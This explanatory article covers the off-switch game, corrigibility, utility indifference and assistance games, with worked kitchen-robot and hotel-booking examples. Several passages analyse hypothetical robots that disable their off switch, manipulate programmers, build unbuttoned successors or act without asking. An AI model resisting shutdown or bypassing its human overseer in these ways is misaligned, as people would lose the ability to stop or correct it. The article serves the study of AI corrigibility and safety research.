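# Off-switch games: when a robot unsure of human objectives lets itself be switched off

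## What is the off-switch problem, and where did the idea of an uncertain robot come from?

The off-switch problem is how to build a capable machine that has no reason to keep people from turning it off. An off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a machine that a person can stop. Its two players are a robot and a human, where "robot" means any artificial system that chooses actions, with or without a body. The robot moves first. It can act without asking, shut itself down, or defer, which means proposing the action, waiting, and carrying out whatever the human decides, including a decision to switch the robot off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the model at the University of California, Berkeley, in *The Off-Switch Game*.

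The Berkeley group proposed leaving the robot unsure of what the human wants. AI research had mostly taken the goal as known, so the groundwork for this proposal came from attempts to write a goal under which a machine would accept shutdown, and from methods for inferring a person's goals from her behaviour.

### Utility, belief and evidence

Both lines of work use the same terms. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the idea from Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in the seventeenth century that people should maximize expected value, through Daniel Bernoulli, who replaced money with utility, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The latter two showed in the twentieth century that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency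 conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. One condition is that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C. When writers in this field say that a machine has an "incentive" to do something, they mean only that doing it has higher expected utility than the alternative, which implies nothing about the machine's feelings.

Suppose a kitchen robot can either brew a pot of coffee or do nothing. The woman it serves wants either coffee or tea. The pot is worth 10 to her if she wants coffee and −8 if she wants tea, because she gets a mess and no tea. Doing nothing is worth 0. The robot's prior, meaning its probabilities before it sees any evidence, is 0.6 for coffee and 0.4 for tea. Brewing has expected utility 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, so the robot should brew.

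Then the robot sees her fill the kettle. Suppose she does this on 90% of the mornings when she wants tea and 30% of the mornings when she wants coffee. To update by conditionalization, the robot multiplies the prior probability of each drink by the probability that she would fill the kettle if she wanted that drink, then rescales the results to add up to one. Tea gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and coffee gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, which rescale to posterior probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Brewing coffee now has expected utility 10/3 − 16/3 = −2, so the robot should not brew it.

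### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to resist

The off switch entered the discussion early, as an aside. Turing (1951), in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk that the BBC's Third Programme broadcast on 15 May of that year, wondered where people would stand if machines came to think better than they do. In the transcript of *Can Digital Computers Think?* he allows that we might keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", and adds that we would feel humbled all the same. He did not ask whether the machine would let us reach the switch. (His blunter line, that we should expect machines "to take control", comes from a lecture in Manchester, according to Russell.)

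In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report it, Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation is an instrumental goal, meaning one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else. A robot that is indifferent to its own existence can still have a reason to avoid shutdown, because shutdown would keep it from finishing its task. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the off-switch paper, joked on a slide that death is not bad in itself; it is just hard to fetch the coffee afterwards (Russell, 2017). His later slides present the argument as a syllogism: the robot must fetch the coffee, it cannot do so if dead, and therefore it must disable its off switch.

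Suppose a robot has a fixed goal worth 10 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected utility is 8 if it sets out at once and 10 if it disables the switch first, so it does better by disabling the switch unless doing so reduces its utility by 2 or more. The calculation ignores the person's reason for pressing the switch, even if she has seen a child in the robot's path.

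The coffee argument applies even if nobody programmed the machine to preserve itself, which some commentators have said would be necessary for it to resist shutdown. The argument does require a fairly capable machine. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, grant that simple agents are easy to shut down with a button. Problems arise when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, persuading its programmers not to press it, or building new agents that have no button. Adding a shutdown routine to an agent that can rewrite its own code doesn't solve this. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, explains that if the rest of the code still searches for ways to make paperclips, and correctly predicts that the routine will mean fewer of them, the search will find the option of deleting the routine.

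### Corrigibility and the attempt at indifference

Soares and colleagues, three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one at Oxford, wanted more than a machine that fails to resist. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off; does not manipulate or deceive its programmers; repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them; and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents. They then cut the problem down to a single button. The programmers have a utility function $U_N$ for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into one function $U$ such that

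1. once somebody presses the button, shutting down is the agent's best option;
2. the agent gains nothing by preventing a press;
3. it gains nothing by pressing the button itself or getting someone else to;
4. it builds successors and helpers only if they obey the button too;
5. in every other respect it maximizes $U_N$.

The obvious combination uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does. It fails because one branch will usually be worth more than the other. If shutdown pays too little, the agent has an incentive to stop people from pressing. If it pays too much, the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed, and an agent that cannot reach the button might do harm on purpose so that its alarmed programmers press it. (*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) disputes that a machine whose goal is its own shutdown would have to manipulate people in this way.)

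Stuart Armstrong, the Oxford member of the group, had suggested balancing the branches. In the version that the 2015 paper analyses, the agent receives a correction on top of $U_S$ whenever somebody presses the button. For a first action $a$, the correction is

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

If normal operation has an expected value of 10 and shutdown has a value of 1, a correction of 9 makes both worth 10 to the agent. The agent then has no incentive to change the chance that its off switch is pressed, and it shuts down when the switch is pressed. This method, called utility indifference, fully meets the first demand.

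It fails the fourth. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines halt when someone presses the button would lower $U_N$ by 0.01, while leaving that feature out would lower $U_S$ by 1,000 if the button were ever pressed. If the agent leaves it out, the correction grows by 1,000.01, which cancels the whole loss and adds 0.01. The agent therefore leaves the feature out, however small the gain in $U_N$ or large the loss in $U_S$.

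In the second failure, an agent with this utility function acts exactly as a $U_N$-maximizer would if it were sure that nobody will press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. Watching the coin has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button on tails. If the button stays unpressed, the coin must have come up heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. It treats a commitment to press the button after bad news as though it prevented the bad news.

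Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypotheticals might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the building site, because compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown is central to the method. Even a perfect balance would leave $U_S$ to define, including whether a machine halfway through putting up a building should stop at once or first make the site safe. There has been more progress on a restricted version in which agents cannot modify themselves, which removes the harder half of the problem. According to Arbital's summary, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong showed that a standard Q-learner, a program that values each situation by the best next step available from it, does not learn to avoid interruptions.

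The 2015 paper also considers an agent uncertain about its own utility function, but dismisses the idea in a few lines. Its example is an agent told to maximize the inner satisfaction of all humans by whatever means. Such an agent would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain only about what the programmers left open, which is how to produce satisfaction, and their mistake was to fix satisfaction as the goal. The Berkeley group made the robot uncertain about what the human wants, which is a broader question, and took its tools from research on learning by observation.

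### Learning what a person wants by watching her

A reward function assigns a number to each step of an agent's behaviour, and a reinforcement learner finds out how to behave to collect as much reward as it can. The task in inverse reinforcement learning is to determine, from measurements of someone's behaviour over time, the reward function that the behaviour optimizes. Russell proposed it in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell gave the standard statement of it in 2000. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so the learner needs a further rule for choosing among them, or a probability distribution over them.

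*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults in using inverse reinforcement learning to give robots their goals. The first is that the robot may adopt a person's goals as its own. A robot that watches people make coffee in the morning should learn that they want coffee, not come to want coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by defining the robot's goal as reward for the human. The second fault is that the method assumes the person acts as well as she can for herself, as if no robot were watching. Someone who brews coffee efficiently in front of a passive robot teaches it poorly. She would teach it better by explaining the steps, showing it where the spare beans are, and letting it try.

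Alan Fern and colleagues had already modelled a helper that does not know its user's goal, in work published in full in 2014. In their hidden-goal model, the assistant infers the goal by observing the user, who is treated as part of the environment. The Berkeley paper instead made the user a player in a game with the assistant. The model, introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is now usually called an assistance game.

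| Part | Symbol | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| World states | $S$ | What is in the kettle, the pot and the cups |
| Human's actions | $A^H$ | Fill the kettle, speak, press the off switch |
| Robot's actions | $A^R$ | Brew, ask, wait |
| Transition rule | $T$ | How likely each next state is, given the present one and both actions |
| Hidden reward parameter | $\theta$ | Whether she wants coffee or tea; only she knows |
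| Shared reward | $R$ | How good each step is for her; both players receive this number |
| Starting probabilities | $P_0$ | The first state of the kitchen, and the 0.6 and 0.4 of the prior |
| Discount factor | $\gamma$ | A number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count |

At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. Because they share the reward, the human does better if the robot understands her, which gives her a reason to act informatively. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that this incentive makes the learning cooperative.

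Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how much this changes behaviour with an example. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1 - \theta$, with $\theta$ anywhere between 0 and 1. If $\theta$ is 0.49 and she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while one of each leads it to make 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Under the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, and a robot that assumed she was choosing as if she worked alone would misread her preferences.

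The same paper reports a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations chosen to teach it than from demonstrations chosen to earn the most reward. The demonstrator was an algorithm, so the result shows what a good teacher would do but isn't evidence of what people do. The authors also concede that their optimal strategies require the human and robot to agree on a code of conduct in advance, which they call infeasible in practice.

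### Russell's three principles

Russell turned the assistance game into a programme for the whole field in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates its three principles: a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and its evidence about them should ultimately come from human behaviour. His 2017 slides had referred to human "values" and called behaviour the "best" source of information about them. For Russell, preferences range over complete futures, and behaviour includes commands, requests, permissions, inaction and the institutions people have built.

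Russell calls machines of this kind "provably beneficial". In his slides, he defines a machine as beneficial to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve our objectives, whereas the older definition of an intelligent machine referred to the machine's own objectives. "Provably" refers to theorems about assistance games. One is that a robot that solves such a game has non-negative value for the human, under certain assumptions about its prior. Another is that the robot has no incentive to disable its off switch if the human is rational. These are proofs about a model, and Russell lists human irrationality, changing preferences and conflicts between people among the open problems.

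Few researchers had studied uncertainty about the objective before, and there was a good mathematical reason. Before the woman fills the kettle, the kitchen robot with its 60/40 prior behaves exactly like a robot that is certain a pot of coffee is worth 2.8. If no further evidence could ever arrive, its designers could write in 2.8 and leave out the probabilities. This no longer works once the robot can learn more, as it did when the woman filled the kettle and the 2.8 became −2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed that a person reaching for the off switch also gives the robot evidence about what that person wants.

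## Why would a robot unsure of human wishes let itself be switched off?

In the off-switch game, the human's decision about the switch is the only new evidence the robot can get. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who circulated their paper on the game in 2016 and published it in 2017, kept the model simple on purpose. They compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, another small game used to represent many more complicated situations. They suggest that, at the extreme, "the human" could be the whole human race and "the robot" all of its AI systems together.

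### Moves, payoffs and knowledge

The robot is considering one action, such as brewing a pot of coffee. The action's utility for the human is $U$. The robot can act without asking, shut down, or defer to the human. Acting without asking includes disabling the off switch before brewing, or bypassing the human in any other way.

| Robot's move | Payoff if the human presses the switch | Payoff if she does not |
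|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | $U$ |
| Act without asking | $U$ | $U$ |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the number in the table because the robot aims to maximize the human's utility. Her decision matters only if the robot defers. The zero for shutdown is a convention, because only differences between options affect the choice. $U$ therefore measures how much better or worse the action is for her than having the robot off.

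The human knows $U$ but the robot does not, which *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models in the standard way for games where one player lacks information. Before either player moves, chance, which game theorists call "Nature", draws $U$ from a probability distribution that both players know. Only the human sees the result, so the robot uses the distribution as its prior.

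Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human can't simply tell the robot her utility function because she can't write it down correctly, although she can tell whether a given action is good for her. They point out in a footnote that even a robot that knew her utility function exactly might still be uncertain because it lacked a fact that she has. For example, the kitchen robot could be sure that she wants coffee but not know that the pot is cracked.

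### The incentive to defer

Suppose the action is worth $u$ to the human, and she lets it proceed with probability $\pi(u)$. Deferring then pays $u$ with probability $\pi(u)$ and 0 otherwise, which averages to $\pi(u)u$. The robot doesn't know $u$, so it averages again over its beliefs and gets $E[\pi(U)U]$. Acting without asking has an expected utility of $E[U]$, and shutting down has 0. The incentive to defer is the difference between deferring and the better of those two:

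$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)U] - \max(E[U], 0).$$

A rational human lets the action proceed if $U$ is at least 0 and stops it if $U$ is negative. Deferring to her keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with 0. To see how much this is worth, split the robot's expectations into two parts. Let $G = E[\max(U, 0)]$ be the contribution of the good outcomes, and let $L = E[\max(-U, 0)]$ be the contribution of the bad ones, counted as a positive number. Acting without asking is worth $G - L$ and deferring is worth $G$, so

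$$\Delta = G - \max(G - L,\ 0) = \min(L, G).$$

Deferring saves the robot $L$ if it would otherwise have acted, and gains it $G$ if it would otherwise have shut down. Both $L$ and $G$ are averages of non-negative numbers, so $\Delta$ is never negative when the human is rational. This is the first half of the paper's Theorem 1.

The other half is that $\Delta$ is strictly positive if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. If the robot gives $U > 0$ a positive probability, then for some $t > 0$ it also gives $U > t$ a positive probability $\varepsilon$. Then $G$ is at least $t\varepsilon$, which is positive. The same argument applied to the bad outcomes makes $L$ positive. Since $\Delta$ is the smaller of $G$ and $L$, it is positive too, so deferring is strictly better than anything the robot can do without asking.

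For the kitchen robot with its 60/40 prior, $G$ is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and $L$ is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. Brewing without asking is worth 2.8 and deferring is worth 6. After the robot sees the woman fill the kettle, the probability that she wants coffee drops to 1/3. If the robot couldn't ask, it would now do nothing. Deferring is still worth about 3.3, because she may want coffee. So the theorem gives the robot a reason to leave the switch working and a reason not to switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had struggled to get both from one utility function.

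The weaker half of the theorem allows $\Delta$ to be zero, in which case the robot is indifferent and nothing in the model stops it from acting without asking. This can happen even when the robot is very uncertain. For example, a robot might believe that an action is worth somewhere between 1 and 1,000 to the human. It knows little about her utility, but it is sure that the action is better than being off, so $L$ is zero and it gains nothing by asking. To gain from asking, it must be unsure whether $U$ is positive or negative.

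### Booking a hotel for Alice

In *Human Compatible*, Russell illustrates the theorem with a hotel booking, and Neth (2025) works through the numbers in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60.

Booking outright has an expected utility of 10, the midpoint of the range. If Rob proposes the booking, Alice will approve it with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and $\Delta$ is 18 − 10 = 8.

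Neth then makes Rob more confident. The range now runs from −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking outright is worth 40. Alice approves with probability 0.9, and the hotel is worth 45 on average when she does, so deferring is worth 40.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that their argument holds even if the robot is highly confident. It does hold here, but $\Delta$, the gain from deferring, has shrunk from 8 to 0.5.

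It shrinks this fast because confidence works on $L$ twice. For a uniform belief running from $-b$ to $c$, with $c$ larger than $b$, the probability that the booking is bad is $b/(b+c)$, and a bad booking costs $b/2$ on average. Multiplying the two gives

$$\Delta = \frac{b^2}{2(b+c)}.$$

Both of Rob's ranges are 100 wide, so cutting $b$ from 40 to 10 makes a bad booking a quarter as likely and, on average, a quarter as bad. $\Delta$ therefore falls by a factor of 16. A theorem about the sign of $\Delta$ does not show this drop, and the size of $\Delta$ matters as soon as anything else enters the calculation.

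### A bell-curve belief

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot $\Delta$ for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With a rational human, $\Delta$ has an exact formula. Let $\varphi$ be the height of the standard bell curve at a point and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of that point. Averaging the positive part of a normal variable gives

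$$E[\max(U,0)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma).$$

This is the value of deferring. Subtracting $\mu$ if the mean is positive, or 0 if it is negative, leads in both cases to

$$\Delta = \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - |\mu|\,\Phi(-|\mu|/\sigma).$$

| Mean $\mu$ | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | Best without asking | Defer | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
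| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 0.083 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.396 | 0.396 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.008 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.0004 | 0.0004 |

The quantity $\Phi(-|\mu|/\sigma)$ is the probability that the robot's best guess about the sign of $U$ is wrong. It is about 16% when $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, and 0.13% when $\mu$ is 3 and $\sigma$ is still 1. It is also the rate at which $\Delta$ falls as $|\mu|$ grows. $\Delta$ rises with $\sigma$ at the rate $\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$, which is always positive, so within this family of beliefs more uncertainty always strengthens the incentive to defer. The range from 1 to 1,000 shows that this isn't true of every belief. A designer also can't simply increase the uncertainty, because a robot with no idea what the human wants is of little use to her.

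### Why lightning is different

Suppose lightning, rather than the human, decides whether a waiting robot loses power. The robot keeps running with probability $p$, regardless of the action's value $U$, so waiting is worth $pE[U]$. This lies between 0, the value of shutting down, and $E[U]$, the value of acting. Waiting can therefore never beat the better of those two options, and it ties only in special cases, such as when lightning never strikes and $E[U]$ is positive.

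In the kitchen example, a rational woman stops the coffee on 40% of mornings, and deferring to her is worth 6 to the robot. If lightning stopped the robot at random on 40% of mornings instead, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68, less than the 2.8 the robot gets by acting without waiting. Since both stop the robot equally often, the difference of 4.32 between deferring to the woman and waiting for lightning comes entirely from which mornings the robot is stopped.

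A standard identity from probability theory makes this general. For any human, rational or not,

$$E[\pi(U)U] = E[\pi(U)]\,E[U] + \mathrm{Cov}(\pi(U), U).$$

The product on the right is the value of waiting if lightning shut the robot off as often as she does. The covariance measures how much more readily she allows actions that are worth more to her. Since lightning never gives the robot a reason to wait, $\Delta$ can be positive only if the covariance is positive. A robot that reasons this way could sensibly protect itself against power surges while leaving the human's switch alone.

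Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the lightning case to distinguish their model from the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues, which they consider essentially the same as a game with a random switch. A robot in that game can at best be indifferent to being switched off, which is what the 2015 paper aimed for. In the published version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say more generally that the robot has no incentive to allow shutdown whenever it treats the human as an ordinary part of its environment, with a fixed chance of pressing the switch. Even a robot that is very unsure of what she wants gains nothing by waiting for her decision if it doesn't take that decision as evidence of what she wants.

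### A robot with no doubt

The covariance also vanishes if the robot is certain of $U$, because then there is nothing for her decision to vary with. Suppose the robot is sure that the action is worth $u$. If $u$ is positive, the robot's best move without asking is to act, and

$$\Delta = \pi(u)u - u = -(1 - \pi(u))\,u.$$

If $u$ is negative, the best move without asking is to shut down, and

$$\Delta = \pi(u)u = -\pi(u)\,|u|.$$

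Neither expression can be greater than zero, and each equals zero only if the human is certain to make the right decision. A robot certain of the human's utility therefore finds deferring optimal only if she is perfectly rational, and even then it is indifferent (the paper's Corollary 1). If the robot is sure that coffee is worth 10 and expects her to stop it by mistake 5% of the time, deferring is worth 9.5, so it does better to disable the switch.

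(Anyone checking this against the paper should know that the formula in its proof appears to have the two cases interchanged. As printed, it would make $\Delta$ non-negative for every human, which contradicts the sentence that follows it. The corollary itself is correct.)

The theorem and the corollary concern only the incentive to accept shutdown that comes from learning what the human thinks of a proposed action. They do not show that a machine will accept shutdown if and only if it is uncertain about human objectives. A designer could give a machine a goal that rewards shutting down, and it would accept shutdown without any uncertainty. A robot might also accept shutdown because it is certain that the human enjoys pressing the button for its own sake. The game excludes both cases by scoring every shutdown as 0.

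### Why averaging throws the incentive away

The kitchen robot's uncertainty made no difference while it had nothing more to learn, and the same holds for an agent with a plan of many steps. Suppose the agent must commit to the plan in advance and will learn nothing further about its reward function $R$. The plan and the world determine how likely each state is at each step, and those probabilities are the same whichever reward function is the true one. So the agent can average the rewards before it adds them up:

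$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(S_t)\Big] = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar R(S_t)\Big],$$

where $S_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\bar R$ is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. Every plan gets the same score on both sides, so the best plan is the same too.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir) and proves a more general version. Its method learns to predict rewards from demonstrations, including clumsy ones, and with enough data its predictions approach the average reward given what the demonstrator did. By the theorem, a robot loses nothing by optimizing this average. This holds in the paper's setting because the demonstrations are over by the time the robot acts.

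A robot that averages over its uncertainty can lose its reason to defer in the off-switch game. Suppose its designers have replaced the coffee's two possible values, 10 and −8, with their expected value of 2.8, and the robot has learned that the woman stops the coffee on 40% of mornings. It values deferring at 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68, as it would if lightning stopped the coffee at random. Since this is less than 2.8, it has an incentive to disable the switch. A robot that kept both possibilities would value deferring at 6. The average preserves everything the robot needs to act on its present beliefs, but it discards the link between her pressing the switch and the coffee being unwelcome.

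*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an agent that will learn its true reward function at some unknown later time. Until then, the agent cannot do better than maximize the average reward across the functions it considers possible. But it also has to consider what state it will be in when it learns the true one. If the chance of learning is the same at every step, its best policy balances the average reward against its ability to do well under whichever reward function turns out to be true, and that chance determines how much weight each gets. An uncertain agent therefore behaves differently from one that just maximizes average reward only because of what it may learn later.

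### What the proof assumes

The calculation behind Theorem 1 takes a few lines because the game has already settled several hard questions.

The theorem assumes a robot that already maximizes the human's utility, and it doesn't cover how to build one. Even a small departure from this assumption can undo the result. Suppose Rob also earns a commission on every booking. In the version with the wide range of doubt, Rob still defers unless the commission is worth more than 20 to it. In the confident version, Rob books without asking if the commission is worth more than 5.

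The example assumes that asking has no downside, so Rob's question takes none of Alice's time and the hotel doesn't fill up while Rob waits for her answer. If asking instead lowers the payoff by more than $\Delta$, the robot does better not to ask. For the confident Rob, that means any loss above 0.5.

The game has only one round, so the robot never has to weigh the current answer against what it could do for her later. The game also ends before the robot can become so sure of her wishes that it stops asking.

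The argument assumes that the human is informed and rational, and that the robot is certain of both. She needs to know only whether the robot's proposed action is good for her, not her whole utility function, but even that can be hard if the action is complicated. Her answer must also reach the robot intact, and Neth points out that a noisy channel might turn a "yes" into a "no". Neth adds that the argument relies on the robot maximizing expected utility and being sure to update by conditionalization.

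Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify another important limitation. In their game, the robot can learn about $U$ only by letting the human decide whether to switch it off. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

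## When is it rational to seek information, and is deferring the same thing?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to an older one in decision theory, which says that free information never has negative expected value. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. The older theorem concerns an agent that learns something and then makes its own choice. A robot that defers also learns something, but the human makes the choice, so the comparison holds only if it doesn't matter which of them chooses.

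### Good's theorem

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was answering a puzzle the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Suppose you are thinking of betting on a horse. You can work out its chance of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, or given that and many other facts. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so why should you bet by the one that uses more? Good answered that you can expect to do better by using more evidence.

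Take an agent that must choose one of a finite set of acts, where $U(a)$ is the utility of act $a$ and depends on facts the agent doesn't know. Before choosing, it can learn which one of several results $e$ is true. The possible results form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. The theorem is

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a E[U(a)\mid e]\ \ge\ \max_a E[U(a)].$$

The left side is the value of learning before choosing, averaged over what the agent might learn, and the right side is the value of choosing now.

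To prove this, let $a^*$ be the best act now. Its expected utility is the probability-weighted average of its expected utilities after each possible result $e$, so $E[U(a^*)] = \sum_e P(e)\,E[U(a^*)\mid e]$. The agent can still choose $a^*$ after any result, so its best choice after $e$ is worth at least $E[U(a^*)\mid e]$. Averaging over the results gives the inequality. The difference between the two sides is the value of information, which is zero only if $a^*$ would still be a best choice after every possible result.

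The kitchen robot illustrates the theorem. Brewing coffee at once is worth 2.8. If the robot first watches whether the woman fills the kettle, there is a 54% chance that she does, in which case brewing is worth −2 and the robot does nothing. There is a 46% chance that she doesn't, in which case the probability that she wants coffee rises to about 91% and brewing is worth about 8.4. Watching first is therefore worth 0.46 × 8.4, or about 3.9, which is more than 2.8. The theorem concerns only what the robot can expect beforehand, so watching can still turn out badly. On 4% of mornings, she wants tea but leaves the kettle alone, and the robot makes her a pot of coffee.

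Ramsey proved a version of Good's theorem before Good did, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, two manuscript pages from the 1920s that were published in 1990. His proof uses the shape of a curve. For the robot, the value of its best choice plotted against its probability of coffee is a line that is flat at zero and then slopes upward. Watching the kettle moves the probability from 0.6 to either 1/3 or 0.91, and the average of those two, weighted by their chances, is still 0.6. Because the line bends only upward, its average height at the two new points, with the same weights, is at least its height at the old one. Torsell also credits Janina Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician, with a closely related argument in 1931. In 1951, David Blackwell compared whole sources of information and showed that adding noise to a signal never makes it more useful, whatever the decision. Leonard Savage proved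 a form of Good's theorem in 1954.

### Costs and changed options

Good assumed that learning changes the agent's beliefs and nothing else. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates the assumption with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When he is asked one last time whether it is dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. His test changed his options as well as his beliefs, since he can't use the match again.

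In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow count information as "free" only if getting it takes no money or time and means missing no opportunities. Neth mentions a less obvious reason it might not be free, which is that Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants.

Even free observations can cause trouble if they never run out. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always make one more free observation and postpone its decision. If it takes every observation, it never acts. Good's theorem justifies observing once before a choice the agent will then make, but not a general rule of observing whenever possible. This limit matters for a robot that can always think of another question.

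### Aversion to risk and vague probabilities

Good also assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends an alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank in the gamble as well as its probability. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of doing at least as well as the better outcome. If $r(p) = p$, the result is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, the chance of doing better counts for less than its probability, so the agent is cautious.

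Ahmed and Salow use a lottery to show what happens to Good's theorem. Somebody draws a number from 1 to 100. The safe option pays $1 million whatever the number. The risky option pays nothing on 1, $5 million on 2 to 11, and $1 million on 12 to 100. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2, and let $r(p) = p^2$. The safe option is worth 1 and the risky option is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so the agent prefers the safe option.

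Now suppose the agent can find out for free whether the number is above 11 before it chooses. If it is, both options pay the same. If it isn't, the agent takes the risky option, because a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. Looking first therefore leads to the same payoffs as choosing the risky option from the start. The agent can foresee this, and before looking it values those payoffs at 0.9901, compared with 1 for the safe option, so it would rather not look. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer values the risky option at 1.09 and takes it whether or not it looks, so looking doesn't lower its expected utility.

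Some philosophers treat this as an argument against such theories. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have given various arguments that only expected-utility maximizers are rational, and Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that these arguments fail. In *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow go further than she does, arguing that if her kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs.

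A similar failure affects agents with imprecise probabilities, which are ranges rather than single numbers. Suppose the kitchen robot is exactly 60% sure of coffee. A panel light is green for coffee and red for tea if it is wired correctly, and the reverse if it is wired backwards. The robot has no idea which, so its probability for correct wiring ranges from 0 to 1. Whichever colour it sees, its probability of coffee then also ranges from 0 to 1. If it judges each act by the worst expected utility in the range, the value of brewing falls from 2.8 to −8, and the robot does nothing, when it would have done better to brew without looking at the light.

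In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) show that Good's theorem does not hold under the plausible existing decision theories for imprecise agents. They prefer theories that merely permit such an agent to avoid free evidence. They also acknowledge that the analysis depends on how an agent should plan a series of choices, which is disputed.

A designer might build either kind of agent on purpose, because it can be attractive for a machine to be cautious about worst cases or to use a range of probabilities when data are limited. One could object that nobody should build these agents if their design makes them avoid information. Neth thinks this objection is reasonable but that following it has a drawback, because many people are themselves averse to risk and ambiguity and might want their machines to share those preferences.

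### Doubt about one's own updating

An agent that maximizes ordinary expected utility with precise probabilities can also have reason to avoid free information. Good's proof assumes the agent is certain that it will update by conditionalization. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner who has good reason not to look, because he believes his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes.

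Suppose the kitchen robot assigns probability $q$ to such a malfunction. If the malfunction happens, the robot brews when the woman fills the kettle and does nothing when she doesn't, which is worth 0.54 × (−2) = −1.08. Watching is then worth $3.88 - 4.96q$. If $q$ is above about 22%, this is less than the 2.8 the robot gets from brewing at once.

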